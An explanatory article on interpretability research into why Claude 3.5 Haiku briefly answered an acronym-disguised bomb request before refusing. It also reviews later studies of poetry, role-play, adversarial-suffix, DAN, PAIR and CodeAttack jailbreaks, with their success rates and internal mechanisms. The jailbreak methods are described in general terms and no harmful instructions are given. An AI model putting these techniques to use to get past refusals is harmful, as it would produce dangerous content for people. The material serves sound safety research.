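# Grammatical coherence and refusal in a jailbroken language model

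## How refusal normally works, and how researchers traced it

In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published an account of what happened inside one of its language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when a disguised request got it to start explaining how to make a bomb. The model wrote a full sentence of instructions before it wrote "However, I cannot provide detailed instructions" and stopped. The timing is puzzling because, if the model could refuse after that sentence, one would expect it to have refused before it.

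In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) attribute the model's delay in refusing to two successive failures. First, the prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words, and the model started to answer before it had internally represented the prompt as a request for a bomb. Then pressure for coherence kept the answer going. A language model tends to continue a sentence in a grammatical and self-consistent way, and a refusal does not fit grammatically into the middle of an instruction.

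Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 as its lightweight production model. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's running list of its models, the company retired it from its own platforms on 19 February 2026, and its latest small model is Haiku 5.5.

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word, word fragment or punctuation mark. At each step, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, often the most probable, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. This procedure never removes a token, so everything the model has already written becomes part of the input for what follows. The model processes its input through a stack of layers. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information at the position of a single token, while attention layers move information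 between positions. Each attention layer contains many attention heads working in parallel. The attention pattern describes how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one.

Refusal comes from training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Its developers then put this "base model" through post-training, or fine-tuning, which teaches it to follow instructions and, as Du, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, to refuse harmful ones. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) lists the usual methods: reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's judgments of answers steer the training; preference optimisation, which works directly from pairs of better and worse answers; and constitutional methods, which rely on written principles.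 Training left Claude 3.5 Haiku with a habit of very often starting its refusals with the word "I", as in "I apologize", which proved useful to researchers.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks disguise the request. Others fill the conversation with examples of bad behaviour for the model to imitate. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. Researchers compare jailbreaks by their attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. Lindsey and colleagues thought that different jailbreaks probably work through different mechanisms, and they described the one they analysed as only "partially effective".

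### Circuit tracing

To explain the model's output, the researchers needed parts they could interpret. The model's own neurons looked unpromising because, in their experience, a single neuron typically has many unrelated functions. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network to imitate the MLP layers using different units, called features, as described in the companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*. A feature becomes active for a recognisable concept or role in the text, such as a word, a sentiment or a position in the grammar. New-sentence features, for example, are active at full stops and similar points where a new sentence can begin. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most.

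Training balanced two penalties, one that grew with any mismatch between the new network's output and that of the real MLP layers, and another that grew with the number and strength of active features. The second penalty makes the result readable because it keeps most features inactive. Of the 30 million features in the version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, only about a hundred are active at any one token.

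Replacing the MLP layers with the features gives a "replacement model", a rough copy of the original. For a small 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues report that their best copy chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts, with the easiest cases left out. To study a particular prompt, they correct the copy so that its output matches the original's exactly. Wherever the features don't fully reproduce the original's computation, they add an error node, which makes up the difference but has no interpretation or traceable cause. They also copy the attention patterns and some scaling factors from the original model's run on that prompt and hold them fixed.

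With those quantities fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is *a* × *w*, where *a* is the first feature's activity on this prompt and *w* is the combined weight of all the direct routes from it to the second. A feature's total input is the sum of the influences that reach it. An attribution graph is a diagram of these influences, running from the tokens of the prompt, through features and error nodes, to one output token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Researchers therefore prune the least influential nodes, which cuts the number of nodes about tenfold but reduces the behaviour explained by roughly 20 per cent. They then sort related features into groups by hand.

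Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with a harmless example. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". This is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the graph describes the repaired copy, which could produce the right output through a different mechanism. To test the hypothesis, the researchers raise, lower or switch off chosen features in the real model and watch how its output changes. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

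Such checks are good evidence, with some qualifications. When Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs, the influence a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The copy's response to an intervention matched the original model's fairly closely one layer later, but less closely in the layers after that. The experiment also holds other activity in place, which guarantees some of the internal effects, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in what the model writes.

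Because the attention patterns are copied, a graph shows what information passed from one token to another but not why the model fetched it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the model's answer, "B", to the letter "B" in the list of options, but it omits the interesting part, which is how the model settled on 1945. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to explain attention patterns through features and include them in the graphs. The jailbreak study could not use this method, although part of the delayed refusal runs through attention.

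By the authors' own estimate, the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues offer them as existence proofs, evidence that a mechanism operates in a given example, and make no claim about how common it is. (Since May 2025 other researchers have been able to draw graphs of their own for models whose weights are public, using the software in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).)

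Disguised requests are hard to study with this method. The features come from ordinary text, so error nodes can dominate the graph when the wording is scrambled or unusual. Ameisen and colleagues tried a garbled request for malware, which the model refused, and found almost nothing but error nodes on the garbled words, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. A graph also shows only active features, so it can help explain why a model wrote a word but cannot directly explain why it failed to refuse. Researchers can get around this by comparing the prompt with a similar one on which the missing features are active. For the bomb jailbreak, that is the same request without the disguise.

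### The refusal of a direct request

When a user asked outright how to make a bomb, Claude 3.5 Haiku declined and suggested a counsellor for anyone struggling with thoughts of violence. The reply began with the token "I". Because the model often opens refusals this way, Lindsey and colleagues treated the choice of "I" as a stand-in for the decision to refuse and drew the graph for that token.

The word "bomb" in the question activates a cluster of features for bombs and weapons. These combine with "make" to activate "making a bomb" features, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those features, together with the text's format as a dialogue in which a human asks an assistant for something, activate the harmful-request features. These are active when a user asks for something dangerous, and they lead to refusal, which in turn promotes the word "I".

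In this graph, refusal depends on a request combining "make" and "bomb". Either word alone can be harmless, since a history of mining mentions bombs and a cookbook is full of things to make. A model that refused at either word would refuse too many harmless requests to be useful. To recognize the dangerous combination, the model has to bring together information from tokens at different positions.

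Lindsey and colleagues ran their interventions on ordinary refusal with a different prompt, where it is easier to see that the refusal depends on a combination. They asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. The model would advertise either product alone, but it refused to advertise the two together. The graph had the same outline as before, with features for the danger of mixing the two chemicals leading to harmful-request features, then to refusal features, then to "I". It also contained features for warning the user, which the assistant and refusal features suppressed.

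The researchers switched off each group of features separately in the real model. Without the features for the chemical danger, the model wrote the advertisement, but it eventually added a warning because the researchers had not suppressed those features on the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in its own answer. Without the harmful-request features, the model also did not refuse immediately, but it still represented the danger and wrote something closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement. Removing the features that mark a dialogue between human and assistant allowed the warning features to activate, and the model opened with a warning in capitals against mixing bleach and ammonia.

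These results support the order of steps in the graph. They also show that the model could represent a danger and act on it without refusing, although responding to danger and refusing happen together in an ordinary refusal.

### Where the harmful-request features come from

Harmful-request features respond to many kinds of request. Lindsey and colleagues propose that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm during pretraining, from text that discusses them, and that fine-tuning then combines these specific concepts into general harmful-request features, which trigger refusal.

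Part of the evidence comes from connection weights that do not depend on any one prompt. The researchers traced these weights backwards from a general harmful-request feature and found features for particular harms, such as assassination and blackmail. These features were not tied to conversations with an assistant. The researchers also drew attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from Sorry Bench, a dataset for testing refusal, and ranked the features by their average influence. Several dozen were consistently influential when the model refused, and they were strongly connected to one another. When the team trained feature networks on pretraining text alone, they found very few refusal features.

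That last finding is weaker than it looks. A network trained only on pretraining text has little chance to learn features that are active mainly in chats, regardless of when those features formed in the model. More generally, the study examined a finished model and did not track the features as they formed. The authors call their evidence suggestive, which seems right.

Work on other models fills some of the gap. The developers of OLMo-3 released copies of the model from successive stages of training, and Reblitz-Richardson used them to track two internal signals, measuring similarity on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction. After 1,000 training steps, the representation of moral content had a similarity of 0.869 to its final form, and this reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. The signal that separates requests the finished model refuses from those it answers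 scored only 0.155 against its nearest counterpart in the base model, about twice the level of a matched control, so post-training built most of it. Du and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and similarly found that the internal direction for refusal changed while the direction for truthfulness stayed much the same.

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether signals for specific harms feed a general harm signal in three small open models. For each of 11 categories of harm, they took the model's internal response and subtracted everything it shared with harm in general, leaving the part specific to that category. They then added this part at one layer while the model processed harmless prompts. The general harm signal usually rose in later layers, and by more than it did after random additions. The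 Anthropic hypothesis requires specific harm signals to influence the general one in this way, though this test used different models and a cruder tool than features.

The same experiments show that a harm signal does not automatically produce a refusal. Adding the component for hate, harassment and violence to the model Qwen2.5 made it judge harmless requests potentially harmful 60.6 percentage points more often, yet it refused only 1 per cent of them. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that harm detection and refusal occur in different places in a multilingual model. The signal distinguishing harmful requests was strongest at layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing up to layer 18 and pointed in an almost unrelated direction.

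Researchers are less sure how many signals govern refusal. As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing a single direction from a model's internal activity suppresses refusal, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Later work found families of directions with the same effects. The several dozen features in Claude 3.5 Haiku also fell loosely into groups by meaning, which is consistent with there being more than one direction. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the single direction may represent harm in general more than refusal itself. They compare the arrangement to a funnel, with many specific harms at the wide end and a few stock refusals at the narrow end, and leave open how narrow it gets. They also ask whether jailbreaks could be classified by where in the funnel they intervene. A disguised request would intervene near the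 wide end, before the model recognizes the specific harm.

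## Why the model begins to answer

The jailbreak prompt gives the model a nonsense phrase of four words whose initials spell "bomb", then tells it to put the initials together and explain how to make one. The prompt contains neither the word "bomb" nor a complete dangerous request, because the model has to supply the object of "how to make" itself. The prompt also tells the model to answer immediately, without reasoning step by step. If the model had first worked through the puzzle in writing, the word would have been in its input before it began the actual answer.

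The answer opened with "BOMB". The attribution graph for this first token suggests that the model wrote the word without first identifying it or the request, whereas a person who solved the puzzle would have the word in mind before writing it down.

### Spelling a word without representing it

Lindsey and colleagues found that the model runs several small computations in parallel. Features for taking first letters and forming acronyms combine with features for each word of the phrase. The first word leads to features that promote tokens beginning with B, the second to features that promote tokens with an O in the right place, and so on. A few features promote two letters at once, such as "bo" at the start.

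The letter features don't have to be combined inside the model to produce the right word. Each one adds to the score, and so to the probability, of every token that fits its letter. A token like "boat" would gain from two of them, but "BOMB" fits the whole set best and gets the highest total. The paper describes this as the letters collectively voting for the word. The paper's interpretation is that no internal representation of "bomb" forms before the model writes it, so the harmful-request features have nothing to respond to.

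The model's spelling mistakes fit this account. It almost always got the first three letters right, but it had roughly a 10 per cent chance of producing something like "BOMBO" or "BOMH". A model that had first retrieved the word "bomb" would be unlikely to misspell it. The graph shows a similar problem with the last letter, since the features for the final B did not raise the score of "BOMB". Ameisen and colleagues had seen similar letter-by-letter assembly when the model completed ordinary acronyms.

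Still, this half of the explanation is less secure. It claims that a representation of "bomb" was absent, but the graph was built from an incomplete set of features, and the representation could in principle sit in the error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues report no intervention on the letter features, so the only evidence for the claim is the graph and the misspellings.

### From "BOMB" to "To make a bomb"

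Once the model had written "BOMB", the word was part of its input and no longer had to be decoded. Features for bombs and explosives became active, as did features for a request for instructions, which responded to the prompt's "tell me how to make". When a user asked outright how to make a bomb, these two groups of features combined to activate "making a bomb" features, which led to refusal. After the disguised prompt, the two groups did not combine. The model's most probable next token was "To", at 87 per cent, followed by "Here" at 8 per cent, and either would begin an explanation.

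In the graph for "To", the main path runs from features for requested instructions to features for giving instructions, including some specific to recipes. The model produces the next words, "make a bomb", even more simply, by copying material already in the text and ordering it with features for the pattern "To (verb) a (noun)". It would have begun a recipe for bread in much the same way. Lindsey and colleagues found no strong path towards refusal in any of these graphs.

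Since the graphs cannot directly explain a missing refusal, the researchers looked for features that might signal harm or refusal and compared their activity with their activity on the direct request. On the token "BOMB" they found two plausible candidates, which reached only about 30 per cent and 10 per cent of their maximum on the direct request. They found little more on earlier tokens. One feature active on "make one" responds most strongly to text about making weapons, but also to text about making other things. At the point where the answer begins, two features reached about 2 per cent of their level on the direct request, and a third, more loosely linked to refusal, reached 30 per cent.

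The hypothesis drawn from this comparison is that the model represented that the topic was a bomb and that the user wanted instructions for making something, but not that the user wanted instructions for making a bomb. The "make a bomb" features were inactive on "BOMB". They became active a few tokens later, on the second "bomb", when the model had written "To make a bomb" and the two halves of the request were next to each other in its own text.

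Only attention layers move information between tokens, so only they could have joined the halves any earlier. In the direct question, "make" and "bomb" are two words apart in the same sentence, but in the jailbreak, "make" is in the user's message, with "one" as its object, and "BOMB" is in the model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the attention heads failed to combine the two.

### Supplying the missing feature

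To test the hypothesis, the researchers activated one of the "make a bomb" features on the token "BOMB", at ten times the level it later reached on "To make a bomb". The harmful-request features rose from about 3 per cent to about 70 per cent of their level on the direct request. The most probable next token changed from "To" to "I", which had a probability of 85 per cent, and the model refused immediately.

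To test whether any strong signal about bombs would set off a refusal, the researchers also activated features that respond to the word "bomb" in general contexts. No strength they tried made refusal the most likely outcome. At 50 times strength, the harmful-request features reached about 22 per cent of their level on the direct request, and the probability of "I" rose from almost nothing to 6 per cent. The extra activity had some effect, since in the published example the model wrote "To make a bomb," and then refused within the same sentence. But activating the general concept much more strongly had far less effect than activating the specific combination.

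The test is good evidence that the combination was missing and that supplying it is enough to restore refusal. It is weaker evidence about what happens at ordinary levels of activity, because ten times is a large multiple. The refusal also appeared only when the researchers let the attention patterns change, so part of the effect depends on a component that the graphs do not explain. The experiment does not show why the combination failed to form, because the researchers added it themselves. The suggestion that attention heads were responsible is still an inference from comparing the two prompts.

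### Requests that look harmless

Because the model's compliance ran partly through recipe features, Lindsey and colleagues asked whether wording that suggests a harmless kind of request generally weakens refusal. Their own evidence comes only from the graph, as they did not switch off the recipe features to see whether the model would refuse. Later studies of other models have tested the broader idea and mostly support it.

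Poetry is one example. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-14B 2,397 harmful prompts. About half were in prose, and the rest were the same requests rewritten as verse. The attack success rate was 10.44 per cent for prose and 46.92 per cent for poetry.

The researchers then tried to find out which poetic device makes the model answer, adding or removing one at a time in 30 pairs of prompts. No single device was decisive. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 successful poems into refusals, and adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers. But those seven changes came from word choice rather than rhyme, because the researchers had replaced openly harmful words with milder ones to make the lines rhyme. When they put the harmful words back into the poems and took them out of the prose, the outcomes changed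 accordingly.

Sorokoletova and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's attention patterns. These distinguished poetry from prose with 98.5 per cent accuracy, but within either format they correctly predicted whether the answer would be safe only about 66 per cent of the time. The model clearly processes poems differently from prose, so the jailbreak does not depend on the format going undetected. It is less clear whether the model detected the harm, because the researchers did not measure this directly. The vocabulary result suggests that detection at least partly failed, as it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the prompt also hid the dangerous word.

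Role-play jailbreaks state the harmful request openly but change the text around it. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) studied four open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Requests were placed in four settings, each with a persona, a scenario and output instructions. Examples include academic threat analysis and a historical case study. The models refused between 41.0 and 99.4 per cent of the plain requests, depending on the model and the test set. Refusal fell to between 0 and 10.4 per cent when averaged over the four settings.

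The researchers tested every combination of the three parts and found that they reinforced one another, so the effect did not come from the respectable setting alone. With no persona present, adding the scenario to the output instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the output instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.4. Making a request look like a legitimate task can therefore weaken refusal a great deal, but in these experiments it worked best when combined with instructions about how to answer or with a change of vocabulary.

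### Harm information that does not reach the answer

Lindsey and colleagues also left open whether models generally struggle to combine information in the prompt with information in their own answer, and whether this difficulty underlies other jailbreaks. None of the later studies discussed here splits a request between prompt and answer as the bomb prompt does, so none settles the question in that form. But they do show that a model can register harm at one point in the text and fail to act on it at another.

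Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token before the answer in several chat models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2. The last token before the answer belongs to the template, the fixed tokens that separate the user's message from the reply. They chose these positions after noticing that models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the template tokens after the instruction were missing.

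The model answers some plainly worded harmful instructions even without a jailbreak. In these cases, its internal state at the end of the instruction resembled its state for other harmful instructions, but by the last template token it resembled its state for harmless instructions that the model accepts. The state at the first position seemed to reflect whether the instruction was harmful, and the state at the second whether the model was going to refuse.

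Another possible explanation was that the model had changed its assessment of the harm between the two positions. To distinguish between the explanations, the researchers appended a question about whether the user's prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". They then altered the model's internal state while it processed harmless instructions. Adding the harmfulness direction switched the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction, which normally makes a model decline, generally left the answer at "No".

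With some jailbreaks, the refusal signal dropped while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, which was right 75 per cent of the time on prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2 by persuasion. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe requests, was right 17.8 per cent of the time. So in many of these cases, Qwen2's internal signals contained the information needed to refuse, but the model answered anyway.

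Role-play seems to work in a similar way. Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and measured how far apart the model's internal representations of the two were. They scored this difference relative to its size without role-play, so 1 means role-play did not reduce it and 0 means it disappeared. In the three models where they could compare successful and unsuccessful role-play, the score for successful attacks was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens where the answer begins. When the model refused despite the role-play, the score at those template tokens was 0.26 to 0.30.

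When the researchers restored the missing contrast at those last tokens, refusal returned in up to 100 per cent of cases at the best settings. That figure is optimistic because they tested the correction on the same requests they had used to derive it. Related edits also made the models refuse harmless requests more often, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The state at these tokens influences refusal, but the edits did not restore a selective judgment about harm. The comparison is also complicated by a standard system message that the plain prompts included and the role-play prompts lacked. Gemma does not accept such messages, so its prompts differed only in the role-play, and it showed the same pattern.

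A result from Llama-3.1-8B bears on the suspicion about attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers replaced the outputs of three attention heads in a single layer with those recorded when the scenario was absent, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points. A few heads can therefore strongly affect whether a model refuses. It is unclear what these heads respond to. The researchers tested whether they distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it, but swapping outputs between different wordings of the analysis instruction also changed the results.

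Another kind of jailbreak interferes with attention more bluntly, by appending a string of apparent gibberish, found by automated search, to an undisguised request. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, generated 1,200 such suffixes for the small open model Gemma2-2B and found that the critical route for their influence again led to the template tokens just before the answer. Blocking attention from the suffix to those tokens consistently made the attacks fail. In successful attacks, the suffix dominated what attention brought to the last of these tokens, and the harmful request contributed almost nothing.

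They then weakened the strongest 1 per cent of contributions from the user's text to these tokens, without singling out the suffix. The attack success rate on Gemma2-2B fell from 60 per cent to 9 per cent, while scores on two tests of general ability dropped by about two points or less. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not measure whether the model had represented the harm at the request's own tokens. Their results suggest that the suffix outweighs the request at the point where the answer is decided, which is closer to overriding recognition of the harm than to preventing it.

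Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure came at an earlier stage than most of these. In the bomb case, the harm signals were weak from the start because the request was not yet complete, whereas in the role-play and persuasion cases the model had a clear harm signal that lost its influence before the answer began. The comparison is rough, since the later studies measured average directions across many requests in open models, while the Anthropic team examined individual features on one prompt. But it suggests that trouble combining prompt and answer is one of several ways refusal can fail, and probably not the common cause of jailbreaks.

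*HARC* (2026) found similar variety in how three attacks affected a model's harmfulness and refusal signals. While the model read the prompt, a persona attack called DAN suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal intact. CodeAttack, which recasts the request as a programming task, suppressed both. With DAN and PAIR, both signals recovered strongly once the model was writing its answer, but too late to change the outcome. Claude 3.5 Haiku's "make a bomb" features also became active only after the model had started answering.

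## Why refusal waits for the end of the sentence

Once Claude 3.5 Haiku had written "To make a bomb," it had largely recognised the request. The "making a bomb" features were active at about 80 per cent of their level when the model was asked the question directly. In the attribution graph for the next token, they activated harmful-request features, which promoted refusal. But features for giving instructions were also active, and the model was more likely to continue explaining than to stop. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a competition between refusing the request and completing an explanation the model has already begun.

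### The chance of refusal at each point

The researchers estimated how likely the model was to turn to a refusal at successive points in its answer.

| Point in the answer | Chance of turning to refusal | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| After "To make a bomb," | About 5% | "I", followed by a refusal |
| After the next word, "mix" | About 30% of completions | A vague reference to chemicals or explosives, then a refusal to be specific |
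| After the first named ingredient | Very low | Continuations of the list, with a combined probability above 99% |
| After the full stop | High | "However" (59%), "I" (12%) or "But" (12%) |

These figures measure slightly different things. The first is the probability of a single word (the paper's overview diagram gives 7 per cent), the second is a share of completions, and the last covers three possible openings with a combined probability of 83 per cent. These differences in measurement don't explain such large gaps between the figures.

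The probability of refusal rose at first as the instructions became more specific, but almost vanished once the model had named an ingredient. It then jumped after the full stop, which added no information about the request. If refusal depended only on how clearly the model represented the danger, its probability should have kept rising as the instructions became more specific. This pattern is the main behavioural evidence that the model's position in the sentence matters.

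The model could refuse in mid-sentence where the grammar left room for it, as the figure for "mix" shows. "Mix" needs an object, and the model sometimes supplied a vague one, then used a relative clause to decline to give details.

The low probability of refusal at the first comma probably has little to do with grammar. When the researchers replaced one word of the coded phrase with another that had the same initial, the model refused at that comma with high probability. The grammar was the same, so the tendencies to refuse and to continue must have been close enough in strength for a small change of wording to reverse the outcome. The full delay therefore depends on fairly exact wording.

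### What changes at the full stop

The graph for "However" shows harmful-request features combining with new-sentence features to promote contrasting words such as "but" and "however". A separate group of refusal features suppresses "However" and promotes "I", which would begin a refusal without any transition. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model may have been ready to refuse but needed a new sentence to do so.

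If so, switching off the new-sentence features should prevent the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues tried this in two ways. When they held the attention patterns at their original values, the probability of "I" rose from 12 to 81 per cent and the model refused directly, so the new-sentence features seemed to affect only the refusal's wording. When they let the attention patterns change in response, the most probable next word became "then", at 98 per cent, and the model went on giving instructions.

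Both runs switched off the new-sentence features and differed only in whether the attention heads could start drawing on different earlier tokens. With attention frozen, the heads drew on the same tokens as in the original run, and the model refused. When attention was free to change, removing the features changed which tokens the heads drew on, and the model no longer refused. This change in attention must explain the different outcomes, so the new-sentence features normally seem to steer attention towards something that refusal depends on.

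An attribution graph holds the attention patterns fixed, so it captures the new-sentence features' minor effect on the choice between "However" and "I". It misses their major effect on whether the model refuses at all. The researchers acknowledge that this key mechanism is absent from their graphs, and they do not identify the attention heads involved or the tokens those heads draw on. The model's own words "To make a bomb" are an obvious candidate for those tokens, since the "making a bomb" features became active there, but the researchers report no test of this.

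The model wrote "then" in lower case directly after a full stop, as if the sentence were still going. The full stop alone was evidently not enough for the model to refuse, and it also had to represent that a new sentence was starting. The experiment does not show whether new-sentence features are specifically connected with refusal, because without them the model might have been unable to change direction for any reason.

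Lindsey and colleagues also found that answers without sentence breaks delayed refusal somewhat, though they show one example and give no rate.

### Refusal features and attention

A later study of the same model makes such a mechanism more plausible. In the November 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, Purvi Goel and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option multiple-choice questions. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about the level of guessing.

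The model still appeared to represent the correct answers. In 93 per cent of cases, features for correct answers were more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. The problem was in the attention heads that normally retrieve the correct option. How strongly a head attends from the current token to an earlier one depends on how the features at the two tokens interact. Here, the interaction between a refusal feature at the current token and harm-detection features at earlier tokens reduced attention to the correct answer.

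Suppressing that one refusal feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent. Suppressing only its effect on attention in some of the middle layers gave the same result, which is strong evidence that the feature worked through attention. But this account is incomplete, because suppressing a harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not consistently help, and some of the interactions involved parts of the model's activity that the features did not capture.

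The study did not involve jailbreaks. It found a refusal feature that steers attention away from an answer, whereas in the bomb case new-sentence features seem to steer attention so that a refusal can begin. The study shows that refusal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku can act through attention, but it does not identify the missing step at the full stop.

### How much of the delay is grammar

Anthropic's public summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), gives grammar a more definite role than the paper does. According to the summary, once the model begins a sentence, many features "pressure" it to stay coherent and finish, and it could refuse only after completing a grammatical sentence. The paper says that the model's behaviour appears to be constrained by self-consistency and grammar, and that the probabilities are "broadly consistent" with this idea. Its graphs contain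 features that promote a grammatical next word, but no graph shows a grammar feature directly suppressing refusal.

Direct suppression may not be necessary. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so strongly favouring one continuation makes the others less likely. A feature that promotes the next item in a list can reduce the chance of "I" without affecting the refusal features. For the middle of the list, though, Lindsey and colleagues report only output probabilities, which do not show which features produced them.

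Grammar alone poorly explains why the model keeps listing ingredients once it has started. After "mix", about 30 per cent of completions turned into a refusal by using a vague phrase and a relative clause. The same construction is grammatical after the first ingredient, since a list can end with "and other things that I will not name", but the model almost never used it there. After a comma inside the list, there was less than a 1 per cent chance of anything except another ingredient, although there had been some chance of refusal after the comma in "To make a bomb,".

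An alternative explanation is that the model completes the list from memory, because the ingredients form a well-known set, much as "red, white and" leads to "blue". Another is a broader kind of self-consistency, where a model that has started to give a specific answer tends to stay specific. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar lists with the same grammar would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

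Work on other models supports a general tendency to continue, but doesn't show that grammar is the cause. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that an opening already in place influenced what even a base model without safety training wrote next. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, tested whether jailbroken models carry a signal of harm while generating text. At points during an answer, they measured the probability the model assigned to a statement that the preceding text was illegal and unethical. This probability separated harmful from harmless answers better during generation than after the answer was complete. They attribute the lack of a refusal to the model's tendency to keep its text fluent. Their measurements support the claim that a harm signal was present,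 but the claim that fluency overrode it is an inference from the model's behaviour.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that track where sentences can end. The April 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* lists the ten features active on the most tokens. One of them marks places where a sentence is unlikely to end, and another marks possible ends of sentences or clauses. The researchers did not test whether either feature affects refusal.

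### When coherence sustains a refusal

In the same edition, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey present preliminary work that follows up on the bomb experiment. They wanted an intermediate case between the direct question and the successful jailbreak, so their prompt spelled out "bomb" with spaces between the letters instead of hiding it in the initials of other words. The model refused immediately. In the graph, the letters led to bomb features, then to harmful-request features, then to "I". But they found no features specific to making a bomb, and the word "make" contributed very little.

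If "make" hardly mattered, changing it should not affect the outcome. The researchers replaced it with "detect", which made the request harmless, but the model still refused, saying it did not provide advice about creating explosives or weapons. It made the same mistake with an ordinary question about detecting a bomb when "bomb" was spelled out with spaces. It answered that question when the word was written normally, and it also answered the request about detection when the successful disguise hid the word.

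Chen and Lindsey drew the graph for the word "creating" to find out why the model misdescribed the request. The word came from the bomb concept combined with a tendency to name something harmful that the model would refuse. They think the opening words "I do not provide" pushed the model to continue refusing, so it supplied a plausible thing to refuse, and creating bombs fitted the sentence better than detecting them.

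They tested this by setting groups of features to minus ten times their normal activity:

- When they suppressed the features that promote the word "bomb", the features for "making" fell to 1 per cent of their original level. The model instead declined to help with identifying or detecting particular individuals or groups, which it does normally refuse.
- When they suppressed the refusal features, the features for "making" became inactive. The model completed the sentence with "bomb detection", which described the request correctly but is not something it normally refuses.

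In the second result, the sentence still read as a refusal even though the researchers had suppressed the refusal features, presumably because its opening words were already in place. Pressure for coherence can therefore keep a model refusing as well as answering. Here it also led the model to misstate what the user wanted.

The follow-up complicates the earlier explanation of why the model began to answer. In the original jailbreak, adding a "make a bomb" feature was enough to produce a refusal. The spelled-out prompt suggests that refusal does not always require such a feature, so something else can probably trigger it too. Disguising a word can also make refusal more likely. Chen and Lindsey confirmed with further prompts that the model refused the spelled-out version more readily than an ordinary question.

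The researchers could not explain why. One bomb feature promoted several harmful-request features, but it was even more active on the ordinary question about detecting a bomb, which the model answered. Tracing the early harmful-request features further back led mostly to error nodes. They speculate that spelled-out words resemble jailbreaks the model learned to refuse during training, but they found no direct evidence for this, such as a feature for obscured text.

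The finding that no "making a bomb" features took part also depends on how the researchers labelled the features. Some seemed to be about bomb-making from the examples in the public display. Chen and Lindsey tested them on more varied text and found, for instance, that one responded more strongly to a question about "bomb" as slang than to a request for bomb-making instructions. This supports their broader label and shows that a narrow set of examples can easily mislead.

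### Whether punctuation helps in general

Lindsey and colleagues left open whether punctuation and other delimiters generally help a jailbroken model correct itself. They had some reason to expect this, because in several of their case studies the model stored important information on full stops, line breaks and similar tokens, and harmful-request features were often active on the line breaks between the user's message and the answer.

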